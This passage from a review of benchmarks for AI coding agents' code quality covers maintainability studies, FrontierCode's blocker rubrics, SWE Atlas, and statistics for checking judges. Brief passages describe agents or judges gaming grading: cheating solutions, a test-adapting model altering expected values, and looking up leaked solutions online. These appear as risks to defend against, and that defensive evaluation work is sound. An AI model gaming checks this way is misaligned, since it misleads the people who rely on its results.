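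About two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, and the agents almost never fixed those failures. Part of the 21.9-point gap comes from the scoring, which counts an old failure against the new attempt. But the old failures also made the new task harder. In one project, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines and lost the line endings. When its next task needed similar code, it copied the faulty logic and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

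The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to extend. The last column is still consistent with a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points on the new task, so some caution is warranted.

Code that passes earlier tests can also fail when later code depends on it. In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The library's developers had defined replacements for some old names once for the whole module, while the agent fixed only the lines its task exercised. The agent's version passed the tests for two tasks in a row. Later code from the project's history relied on the module-wide definitions, so eight of the ten tests for the third task failed. The failures are partly due to the later code having been written for the original version, since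 a developer adding code to the agent's module would have noticed that the names were undefined.

### Why the two studies disagree

CodeThread also required the agent's first version to pass existing tests, but it found an average drop of about 5 points where SWE-Maintain found none. Several differences between the set-ups could explain this.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50 in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
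| Agent's earlier work | rewrites the functions that the next task concerns | solves one or two earlier tasks |
| Size of the later change | 3.3 files on average | 1 file at the median |
| Tests for the earlier work | the project's existing tests | hidden tests for each earlier task |
| Check on run-to-run variation | none | first task, from identical code |

Project size probably matters. CodeThread's projects include Django and scikit-learn, which are far larger than the typical SWE-Maintain repository. An agent can read a 1,744-line program in full, so awkward code may not hinder it much. Within CodeThread, the gap averaged 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes involve a single file, and 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where fixes involve five files on average.

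The later task in CodeThread also always involves code that the agent wrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are functionally independent of the earlier ones, so they can hardly show whether the agent's code is hard to extend.

SWE-Maintain and CodeThread have no models in common, and those in SWE-Maintain are newer. GPT-5 and GLM 4.7 differed by almost 8 points within CodeThread, so a different choice of models could easily change the average.

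The two sets of tests probably also catch different faults. SWE-Maintain's hidden tests check the behaviour the agent had just added, so a changed error or default value would often put the agent's code in the failing group. CodeThread's existing tests may miss such details, and the same kind of fault would then count as poor maintainability. If we drop the 54 failures that the judge traced to differences in the first version, CodeThread's gap shrinks from about 5 points to 3. A 3-point gap is within the range consistent with SWE-Maintain's results on the new task alone, but not when earlier tests also have to pass.

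Selection affects both studies. Only a third of SWE-Maintain's pairs are in the group that shows no disadvantage, and their tasks were easier, since agents working from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of them and only 23.7% of the rest. A difficulty that appears mainly in harder projects would not show up in that group. CodeThread drops cases in which the agent's first version already passed the tests for the next issue. If that issue is a bug report, the human code contains the bug and the agent's code does not, so dropping these cases makes agent code look worse. SWE-Maintain also removes tasks that an agent had already solved, but it removed only ten.

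Finally, models may remember the human code, as OpenAI found with some SWE-bench patches. A remembered patch will fit the original function better than a rewritten one. This can't be the whole explanation, because for three of the four models the gap was larger on SWE-Bench Pro than on the older, more widely circulated SWE-bench Verified.

An experiment could settle whether agents write code that is harder to extend by using large projects newer than the models' training data and comparing three versions of the same functions: the original, an agent's rewrite, and a rewrite by a developer who had seen only the description. If both rewrites did worse than the original, the cause would be replacing the original, not the agent's authorship. The next step would be to add tests for the original's errors and default values and repeat the comparison with only the rewrites that passed. If the gap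 disappeared, it would have come from untested behaviour, but if it remained, it would be good evidence that agents' code is harder to extend. If about 18% of pairs had different outcomes, as in CodeThread, the experiment would need roughly 560 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

### Changed requirements and longer histories

Other benchmarks test later changes without comparing the result with a human-written version. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaintainBench, which takes problems from five existing benchmarks and alters the requirements in four ways: adding a feature, changing the interface, changing a data structure or requiring new error handling. One system writes the original program, and a fixed model such as GPT-4o-mini then adapts it. The benchmark records whether the adapted program works and how much of the code changed.

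The researchers also built MaintainCoder, a team of agents that plans a program's structure before writing it. On one set of problems, the fixed model could adapt 50.5% of MaintainCoder's programs within five attempts, compared with 35.5% of those GPT-4o-mini wrote alone. The change affected 29% of the code in MaintainCoder's programs and 140% in the others, meaning that more lines changed than the original programs had.

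The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because MaintainCoder's programs needed slightly more changed lines (19 against 17). The percentages suggest that its programs were about five times as long as the others, so an edit of similar size changed a smaller share of the code. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because good structure can take more lines, but padding a program also lowers the percentage.

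The comparison also doesn't separate structure from correctness. DeepSeek-V3 solved 66% of the original problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 44%. The fixed model later adapted 59.5% of DeepSeek-V3's programs and 35.5% of GPT-4o-mini's, possibly because DeepSeek-V3's code had fewer bugs to begin with. Comparing only programs that passed the original tests would show how much of the difference comes from structure.

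In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) follow agents over a much longer period. In each of the 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a real project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another implements them.

The score for a round is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agent has closed. If the old version passes 40 tests and the later one 60, code that passes 50 scores 0.5. Code that passes fewer tests than the old version gets a negative score. With $a_i$ as the score in round $i$, the overall EvoScore is

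$$\frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}.$$

Later rounds count more if $\gamma$ is above 1. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in three rounds gets 0.60 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.77 with $\gamma = 2$, while one that scores 0.6 throughout gets 0.60 either way.

Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Such failures matter to anyone maintaining a project, but they don't show that the agents' own earlier code was to blame, because the remaining requirements also get harder as an agent works through the easy ones. To separate these two causes, Chen and colleagues would have to give agents the same late requirements on top of human-written code.

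### Whether static scores predict the outcome

These studies give little reason to predict maintenance problems from static scores. Besides CodeThread's regression, Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size, complexity and number of dependent parts, made the next task more likely to fail. None had a clear effect. The agent's history was more likely to help if the earlier change had touched functions the next task needed, or if the changed code was less complex. But they ran 24 such tests, and about one would look significant by chance.

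The choice of score can also change which code ranks higher. In MaintainBench, a system called MapCoder improved the Maintainability Index of GPT-4o-mini's code from 57.8 to 66.1 on contest problems but worsened its cyclomatic complexity from 6.1 to 7.3. In SWE-CI, 15 of 20 models beat the human code on Pylint's score, but all 20 did worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index.

These results don't prove that complexity is harmless. CodeThread's agents worked from descriptions that listed the implementation steps, and they could not change how the program was divided into functions, so the two versions could not differ much. The intervals are also wide. The one for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so an effect almost as large as that of changed error handling is still possible. SWE-Maintain's analysis had only 36 cases in which the agent's history made a task fail.

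The best case for a static score comes from CodeHealth, the company CodeScene's rating of files from 1 to 10 by the number and severity of code smells. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers found that CodeHealth agreed with human judgements of maintainability better than competing metrics or the average expert did. However, those judgements did not measure how hard the code actually was to change.

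### When people make the later change

Code that is easy for an agent to extend may not be easy for a person. An agent can search every file in seconds and read thousands of lines without getting tired, whereas a person comes to understand the code slowly. Patel and colleagues left out the comparison in which people extend agent code because it would have required recruiting many developers.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on code that people had written with AI assistants. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, some added a feature with AI assistance and others without it. In the second, 75 new participants each received, at random, one of the solutions that had passed the acceptance tests and extended it without AI.

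Participants took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI assistance. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the result is compatible with a large speedup or a substantial slowdown. The final code had almost the same average CodeHealth in both groups (8.49 and 8.44, respectively). In a further analysis, code that came from habitual AI users scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, by about 0.10 points.

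The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The recorded times were also noisy, which could easily hide any difference caused by the code. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of their times are their own later estimates. Others spent hours setting up their computers or learning the Java tools. One participant who took an hour and a half said that the code changes had probably taken less than five minutes.

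Random assignment made the two groups of second developers comparable, but the first developers were not randomly assigned. The researchers let those who preferred AI use it, to reduce the risk of participants breaking the rules. The AI group contained more Java beginners, so its code might have been better if the same people had written both versions. The researchers adjusted for Java skill in part of the analysis but could not adjust for every difference between people who like AI assistants and people who don't.

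Some details suggest that AI assistance might cause problems in later work. People extending AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other code. Code volume is another possible problem. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. CodeHealth averages over files, so adding a lot of tidy code raises the score but also gives the next developer more to read.

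The results are also weak evidence about today's coding agents. The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with code completion and chat, and they decided what went into the program. Borg and colleagues point out that their data largely predate autonomous agents. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the CodeHealth score, but the completion times don't depend on that score.

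Running CodeThread with human participants would be expensive because people remember a task they have already done. Different people would have to work on the two versions, so differences in skill would no longer cancel out. If 60% succeeded on one version and 55% on the other, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They could use fewer people by measuring time instead of success, but only if they provided a working set-up and recorded the time spent on the code itself.

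Project histories provide larger samples but no controlled comparison. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found that commits involving AI were smaller but needed more follow-up changes over time. The code may have been worse, or developers may have used AI more for features that were still changing. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a study of how AI-generated code affects projects across releases, describes the long-term effect as an open question.

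## Grading code against a written rubric

With a written rubric, maintainers do most of their work at the start and don't have to read every new model's patches. For each task, a maintainer lists what a mergeable patch must do and what it should do, and software then checks any number of patches against those criteria.

Cognition's FrontierCode is the most elaborate example so far. More than 20 developers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source repositories that they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. Lu and colleagues can then run each model five times on every task and grade the resulting 750 patches per effort setting without going back to the maintainers.

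The agent gets a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's general rules on testing, linting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Short descriptions make the rubric harder to write because it has to accept many different solutions but still reject those a maintainer would send back.

### A grading method for each quality

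FrontierCode grades patches on six qualities, and only one of them always needs a model judge.

| Quality | Grading method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | hidden tests, which a model may adapt to the patch | all the tests pass |
| Regression safety | a command that checks existing features | the command reports no error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | the project's build, lint and style commands | the commands report no error |
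| Test correctness | the agent's own tests, run on the unfixed code | the tests fail |
| Scope | limits on which files change, and how much | the changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality | a model judge, which reads the changes | the judge's score reaches a threshold |

Hidden tests can reject a valid patch because of a name, as happened with the `get_annotation` import in OpenAI's audit. For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode uses a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests or the agent's code so that details such as function names and error messages match before the tests run. This works only if the model does not change the expected behaviour. If `late_fee` should return 1000 and the patch returns 990, a model that changes the expected value to 990 will let the faulty patch pass.

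Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code shows whether they detect the problem at all. Suppose the library wants to charge 50 cents a day for late DVDs after the usual three free days, so that a DVD five days late costs 100 cents. An agent adds these tests:

```python
assert late_fee(5) == 50
assert late_fee(5, item="dvd") == 100
assert late_fee(5, item="dvd") is not None
```

The first assertion passes on the old code, so it alone would not meet the criterion. The other two fail there because the old function has no `item` parameter. But the last one would accept any fee, so failing on the old code is weak evidence that a test is good when the task adds something new. `assert False` would also meet the criterion unless the evaluator requires the tests to pass on the finished code.

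*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses a stricter check. It runs the agent's tests twice, once on working code and once after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the relevant code was a function that processes incoming mail, and the stub replaced it with the single line `return 0`. GPT-5.4's tests gave the function messages it had already seen, for which 0 is the right answer, so the tests passed on the stub too.

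FrontierCode's scope criteria can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. They can also cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. A model judge checks limits that are harder to state in numbers, such as keeping a change inside one function. For the DVD task, a maintainer might allow changes only to the fee module and its tests, with at most 40 changed lines.

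*Learning to Commit* (2026) instead measures scope by comparison with the golden patch. It uses Jaccard similarity to compare the files each patch changes, rather than the words. If the golden patch changes three files and the agent changes four, including two of the same ones, the patches change five different files in total and the overlap is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. It also measures the relative difference in patch size, so a patch of 180 lines scores 0.5 against a golden patch of 120. Evaluators can compute both measures for any benchmark with golden patches, without setting limits by hand. However, a size score of −0.5 means only that the patch is half as long as the golden patch, and the agent could have found a neater solution or done half the work. FrontierCode's caps do not penalise shorter patches, so missing work has to be caught by its other criteria.

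### Blockers, weights and the zero rule

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults for which they would refuse to merge, including some that have nothing to do with correctness, such as slow code or changes outside the allowed scope. Most questions of style, type safety and readability are non-blockers. Each criterion $i$ also has a weight $w_i$. If $x_i$ is 1 when the patch meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, then

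$$\text{score} = B \times \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $B$ is 1 if the patch meets every blocker and 0 if it fails any of them.

Here is a possible rubric for the DVD task, with the results for two patches.

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees are correct for books and DVDs | yes | 3 | pass | pass |
| The new tests fail on the old code | yes | 2 | pass | pass |
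| Only the fee module and its tests change | yes | 2 | pass | fail |
| Both daily rates are named constants | no | 2 | fail | pass |
| The function's description mentions DVDs | no | 1 | fail | pass |

Patch A meets all the blockers and gets 7 of the 10 points, so it scores 0.7. Patch B gets 8 points and is nicer to read, but it fails a blocker by changing an unrelated settings file, so it scores 0. A plain weighted average would put B ahead, although the maintainer would merge A and send B back. Giving a 0 for any failed blocker prevents good style from making up for a fault that rules out merging.

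But B now scores the same as a patch that deletes the fee module, even though the maintainer could fix B in a minute by restoring one file. METR's progress ratings distinguished between such patches. The score also depends heavily on how the maintainer classifies one criterion. If the scope limit were a non-blocker, B would score 0.8.

Patch A fails both style criteria and still gets 0.7 because the blockers carry seven of the ten points. No patch can get a score between 0 and 0.7 under this rubric, so most of the scale goes unused. To distinguish well-written patches from barely acceptable ones, the maintainer would have to give the non-blockers more weight.

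Two models with the same average score can also differ in how often their patches pass and how well the passing patches score. A model's average score is its pass rate (the share of patches that meet every blocker) multiplied by the average score of the patches that pass. A model that passes 50% of the time with an average of 0.9 gets 45%, and so does one that passes 75% of the time with an average of 0.6. A team that wants to merge patches with few changes might prefer the first model, while a team that reviews every patch anyway might prefer the second. Lu and colleagues report the pass rate beside the score, so readers can divide the score by the pass rate to get the average for passing patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page that tracks the results, charts only the score.

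Neither figure separates code quality from correctness, because a patch that fails the hidden tests gets zero, just like one that works but breaks a design rule. To measure quality on its own, an evaluator would have to report how many of the patches that pass the tests still fail another blocker.

### How to test a rubric

A badly written rubric will make the same mistake thousands of times, so Cognition has its authors attack their own criteria before using them.

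1. The author picks a grading method for each criterion and records the reason for including it. Tests and commands handle whatever they can decide, and a model judge handles matters such as idiom, readability and architecture.
2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a bad solution. Cognition's agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes.
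4. The author writes four different solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%.
5. An experienced reviewer goes through the task with the author, and then a Cognition researcher does the same. For a random subset, researchers also solve the task themselves. Any reviewer can send it back, and most tasks go through several rounds.

In the DVD task, a cheating solution might return the right fee only for the few values the tests use. A valid alternative might keep the rates in a dictionary instead of two constants. If the judge rejects that alternative because the criterion asks for "named constants", the author should rewrite the criterion to say the rates must not appear as unexplained numbers in the calculation. The author would also find the problem with the weights when writing the four graded solutions, because no patch they could write would score 0.3.

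These steps work best against faults that the author can imagine. The same person writes the rubric, the cheats and the alternative solutions, so a design that never occurs to the author may still fail unfairly. Patches from real agents help because models take approaches that people don't expect, such as Claude Opus 4.8's mix of `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr`.

### Scores from June to October 2026

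At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 got 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Headlines used the low figure, but Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. If the same effort setting was best for all three sets, it averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, got only 3.8% on the hardest tasks, but the same calculation gives it about 79% on the easiest. Claims about how far models are from writing mergeable code therefore mean little unless the subset is specified.

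Version 1.1 dropped the separate score for the hardest 50 tasks. It also added a rule on internet use, because agents can legitimately look up documentation but might also find the solution online. According to Epoch AI, a run now scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on October 27, 2026, introduced new tasks, including security patches and performance work, from 55% more repositories. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The table compares scores on the two versions, using each model's best effort setting. The version 1.1 scores cover the 100 hardest tasks.

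| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Some of that growth may come from the zero rule, because the new tasks have 43% more blockers. Suppose a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 70% of tasks with seven blockers but only 60% of tasks with ten. For a model that meets each one 90% of the time, the pass rate falls from 48% to 35%. The gap between the two models widens, although neither has become worse at meeting any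 single criterion. Real blockers are not independent, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

Version 2.0 also emphasizes what Cognition calls thoroughness more, which covers requirements that an agent should infer from the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, a thorough agent fixes both. Maintainers care about this, but it is largely about correctness. The lower scores on version 2.0 are not evidence that models write less readable code than version 1.1 suggested.

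In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an auditing agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported. An evaluator who bases a rubric on the merged patch without such an audit may reward agents for copying its mistakes.

### Cognition's stake in the results

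Cognition sells Devin and trains models for it, so it is grading its competitors. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announces its latest model and gives the model's FrontierCode score in the second sentence. Even if the company never trains on the benchmark's tasks, it may train its model towards the same idea of good code that the benchmark's rubrics reward.

The published scores show no clear sign of such an advantage. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2 leads that base model by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. The lead is 4.5 points on DeepSWE, which Cognition did not write, and 4.5 and 5.8 points on two versions of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The training seems to have helped about as much on other groups' benchmarks as on Cognition's own.

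Outsiders can't check much beyond the scores. Cognition keeps the tasks private so they don't end up in training data, although it offers to evaluate other companies' models. Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of part of their analysis because they couldn't get the data. Keeping the tasks private also only partly protects against leaks, since the repositories are public and many tasks started as merged pull requests.

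The launch post's main claim about accuracy is also unclear. Near the top, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, it says FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and it counts false negatives as misclassifications. If a benchmark wrongly accepted 10 of every 100 patches and wrongly rejected 20, cutting only the false positives by 81% would leave about 22 errors, while cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 6.

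SWE-Bench Pro is an easy baseline to beat, as OpenAI's audit showed. The dispute rates Kadam reports imply that DeepSWE's verdicts were 96% less likely to be challenged than SWE-Bench Pro's. Cognition used a different measure, but this suggests that an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro is not unusual.

### Refactoring rubrics in SWE Atlas

SWE Atlas has published its tasks and judge prompts, so anyone can read its criteria. Seventy of its 284 tasks ask for refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Tests are especially uninformative for these tasks because the code already works, so an agent that did nothing would pass all the existing tests.

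Each refactoring task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average, of four types:

- code maintainability: the agent has done the restructuring, for instance by merging duplicated code;
- artifact cleanup: no old definitions, helper functions or unused imports remain;
- negative criteria: the patch avoids specific faults, such as breaking an interface;
- documentation: comments and documents match the new structure.

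In SWE Atlas, a patch must pass the tests and meet every criterion of the first three types. The judge also grades documentation, but that grade doesn't affect whether the patch passes. SWE Atlas makes the same types of criteria mandatory for every project, whereas in FrontierCode each project's maintainer decides what would block a merge. The SWE Atlas approach is more uniform but less tailored to each project. It also means that a forgotten import can fail a patch but an outdated comment can't, even though the comment could cause the next developer more trouble.

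Three experts independently reviewed every task, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed any criterion that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. They also handle naming differently from FrontierCode. In 64% of the refactoring tasks, the description specifies the interface that the new code must offer, so the hidden tests can call it without a model adapting the tests. The drawback is that the agent no longer has to design that interface.

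If graded by tests alone, every model that the researchers ran on their common set-up would have passed 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Pass rates on the mandatory criteria were 15 to 40 percentage points lower. FrontierCode's combined score does not allow this comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result on refactoring, at 48.6%.

One task, from the load-testing tool k6, was to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and remove an old method and two fields. Opus 4.7 did both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old code in place. Its patch failed a hidden test because the new method also reran its code on every call instead of returning a saved result. Without that bug, the patch could have passed the tests despite leaving the project with two ways of doing the same thing.

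A gap between test results and rubric scores shows that experts object to code that works, but not that the code would be harder to maintain. Berndt and colleagues note that the link between rubric scores and qualities like maintainability still needs validation. They also plan to study whether static analysis could replace some of the judge's work. That seems promising for checking cleanup, since a linter can find an unused import more reliably than a model can, but less promising for judging whether an agent has put a new module in a sensible place.

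### Criteria from past code reviews

Few projects have maintainers who can spend 40 hours on each task, but many have years of review comments in which maintainers explained what they would and wouldn't accept. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn such comments into criteria, which they call design constraints.

The model reads a review discussion six comments at a time and extracts individual suggestions, such as letting an error reach the caller instead of catching it locally. It then checks the project's history to see whether the developers adopted each one. In a second step, it groups suggestions that address the same problem and records the options, the reasons for them and when each applies. This produced 10,885 constraints. Matching them to benchmark issues and checking them by hand left 1,787 constraints for 495 issues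 from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, between three and four per issue.

A model judge then decides whether a patch respects the constraints. Fewer than half of the patches that resolved their issue satisfied every constraint. Passing the tests was barely associated with respecting the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeded 0.11. On the SWE-Bench Pro issues, models running in the same agent software differed by less than 12 points in how often they satisfied the constraints, despite large differences in their pass rates.

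A Django issue shows what such a constraint can add and how it can overlap with correctness. Some database queries returned duplicate rows, and developers first fixed this with a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed the tests, but they later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL. Almost ten years later, reviewers compared three approaches and settled on a different one, `Exists()`. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro chose `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test. The review discussion explains why that patch is unacceptable, but a test run on PostgreSQL would also expose the problem. Some of the violations that Yu and colleagues count may therefore reflect gaps in the tests rather than differences in design.

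The researchers also gave agents the constraints for each issue in advance, but the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 points and stayed above 30%. This suggests that ignorance of the project's customs isn't the main problem. Agents may struggle to apply rules they know, some constraints may not fit the issue, or the judge may find violations where a maintainer would see none. Grading the golden patches the same way helps distinguish these explanations. If the judge also found violations in 30% of them, most of the problem would lie in the constraints or the judge.

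## Checking a model judge against human reviewers

Grading golden patches can show that a model judge is too strict overall, but not which of its verdicts are wrong. People have to grade some of the patches the judge graded to find those errors, because nothing else in the benchmark would catch the judge's mistakes on questions that tests and linters can't answer.

### What to ask the judge

Evaluators can put a question to a judge in three forms.

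| Form | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | How readable is this function, from 1 to 10? | averages over many patches | a 7 can mean different things to different judges |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two functions is easier to read? | small differences between solutions | both may be unacceptable |
| Yes-or-no criterion | Does the fee calculation contain unexplained numbers? | rubrics, especially blockers | covers only what somebody wrote down |

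Pairwise comparisons need the most judgements. With ten models, each task has 45 pairs, which takes 90 judgements if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Scoring each answer separately takes only 10.

The evaluator also decides what the judge sees besides the patch. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a reference patch and the test results along with the agent's patch, and it can give full credit to a different solution that meets the same requirements. A reference helps a judge notice missing work, but it may also make the judge harsher on a valid design that looks different. With test results, the judge doesn't have to guess whether the code works. But when scoring readability, it may mark down a patch's style because the patch failed the tests. Evaluators can avoid this by grading only patches that pass.

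### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a judge and a human reviewer each decide whether to accept the same 100 patches.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 50 | 12 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 30 |

They agree on 80 patches, so raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. The judge accepts 62% of the patches and the reviewer 58%, so if their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept 0.62 × 0.58 = 36% and both reject 0.38 × 0.42 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

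$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.58,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Raw agreement is misleading when most verdicts go the same way. If the judge and the reviewer each accept 90 of 100 patches but never reject the same one, they still agree on 80, yet kappa is −0.11. The gap was smaller in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra decided whether each of 80 code changes was necessary. They agreed on 72 (90%), but kappa was only 0.63.

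Scores on a scale need other statistics. Weighted kappa treats a one-point difference as less serious than a five-point difference, and Krippendorff's alpha can do the same for any number of raters. A correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge always scores patches two points higher than the reviewers do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, but it will pass patches that they would fail.

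Kappa doesn't measure how the judge's errors affect a comparison between models. In the example, the judge accepts 86% of the patches that the reviewer accepts and 29% of those that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer would accept 30% of one model's patches and 80% of another's, the judge will accept about 46% and 75%, so a 50-point gap shrinks to 29 points. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this with the same formula used for lenient maintainers. But this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. If it is more lenient towards one of them, even the ranking may be wrong.

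### The limit set by human disagreement

Suppose each reviewer reaches the right verdict on 85% of patches, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers would then agree on about 75% of patches. A flawless judge would agree with either reviewer on only 85%. A judge that agrees with one reviewer on 75% is as accurate as a second reviewer. The majority of three reviewers would be right on 94% of patches, so a panel is a much better standard than a single reviewer.

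Clear instructions also help reviewers agree. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) considered using an existing set of developers' ratings of code summaries, but alpha was only about 0.2 on how well a summary covered the code. They collected new ratings from nine people, with written definitions for the scores, and alpha on the same question was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The summaries and raters were also different, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement.

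A judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters of feedback for programming students agreed with each other about 80% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 agreed with them about 70% of the time. The people, unlike the model, had practised using the rubric. *Trace2Eval* (2026) tests judges on coding agents' work. In 93.0% of cases, its judge matched the settled human verdict on whether the work was usable, compared with 92.9% for individual people. However, any grade above zero counted as usable, so this figure doesn't show whether the judge can tell good work from mediocre work.

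### Results for different kinds of judgement

Many studies of code judges test whether they can recognise correct code. Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge Java and Python functions without a reference solution, then compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo did best overall, but its agreement with the tests was low, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. These models are now old. The result also doesn't carry over to readability or design, because a judge can miss a bug in a function and still assess its names sensibly.

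The study's second task, rating summaries of Java code, is closer to judging quality because no test can grade a summary. GPT-4-turbo's agreement (alpha) with the median of three human ratings was 0.58 for coverage, 0.40 for conciseness and 0.29 for how easy the summary was to read. An evaluator who checked the judge only on coverage would have trusted it too much on the other two.

Judges do better on explicit rules. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build complete programs, mostly in C++, and used a judge for part of the code review. The judge matched the human annotators' majority verdict on whether a program broke one of the task's rules 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710. Scripts checked rules that a text search can decide, such as bans on certain headers, while the judge checked harder ones, such as whether a program misused the file system as a database.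 The researchers also report a strong correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings on qualities such as readability, but a judge can be too generous and still correlate strongly with human ratings.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) has more direct evidence on code quality. Two developers with more than eight years of Java experience counted the problems in 100 patches, covering 18 kinds that reviewers commonly look for. The model judges' counts correlated with the developers' average at 0.395 to 0.684. Squaring these correlations shows that the judges' counts account for 16% to 47% of the variation in the human counts. That may be enough to compare averages over many patches, but too little to decide whether a particular patch needs more work.

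How close two scores must be to count as agreeing can change the result as much as the choice of judge. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, ran a pilot on CODAL, a benchmark in which a judge scores answers out of 10 on readability, style, complexity, explanation and instruction following. They compared three judges with one human annotator on 200 problems and measured how often their scores were within one, two and three points of each other. The last column shows how often two scores picked at random from 1 to 10 would be that close.

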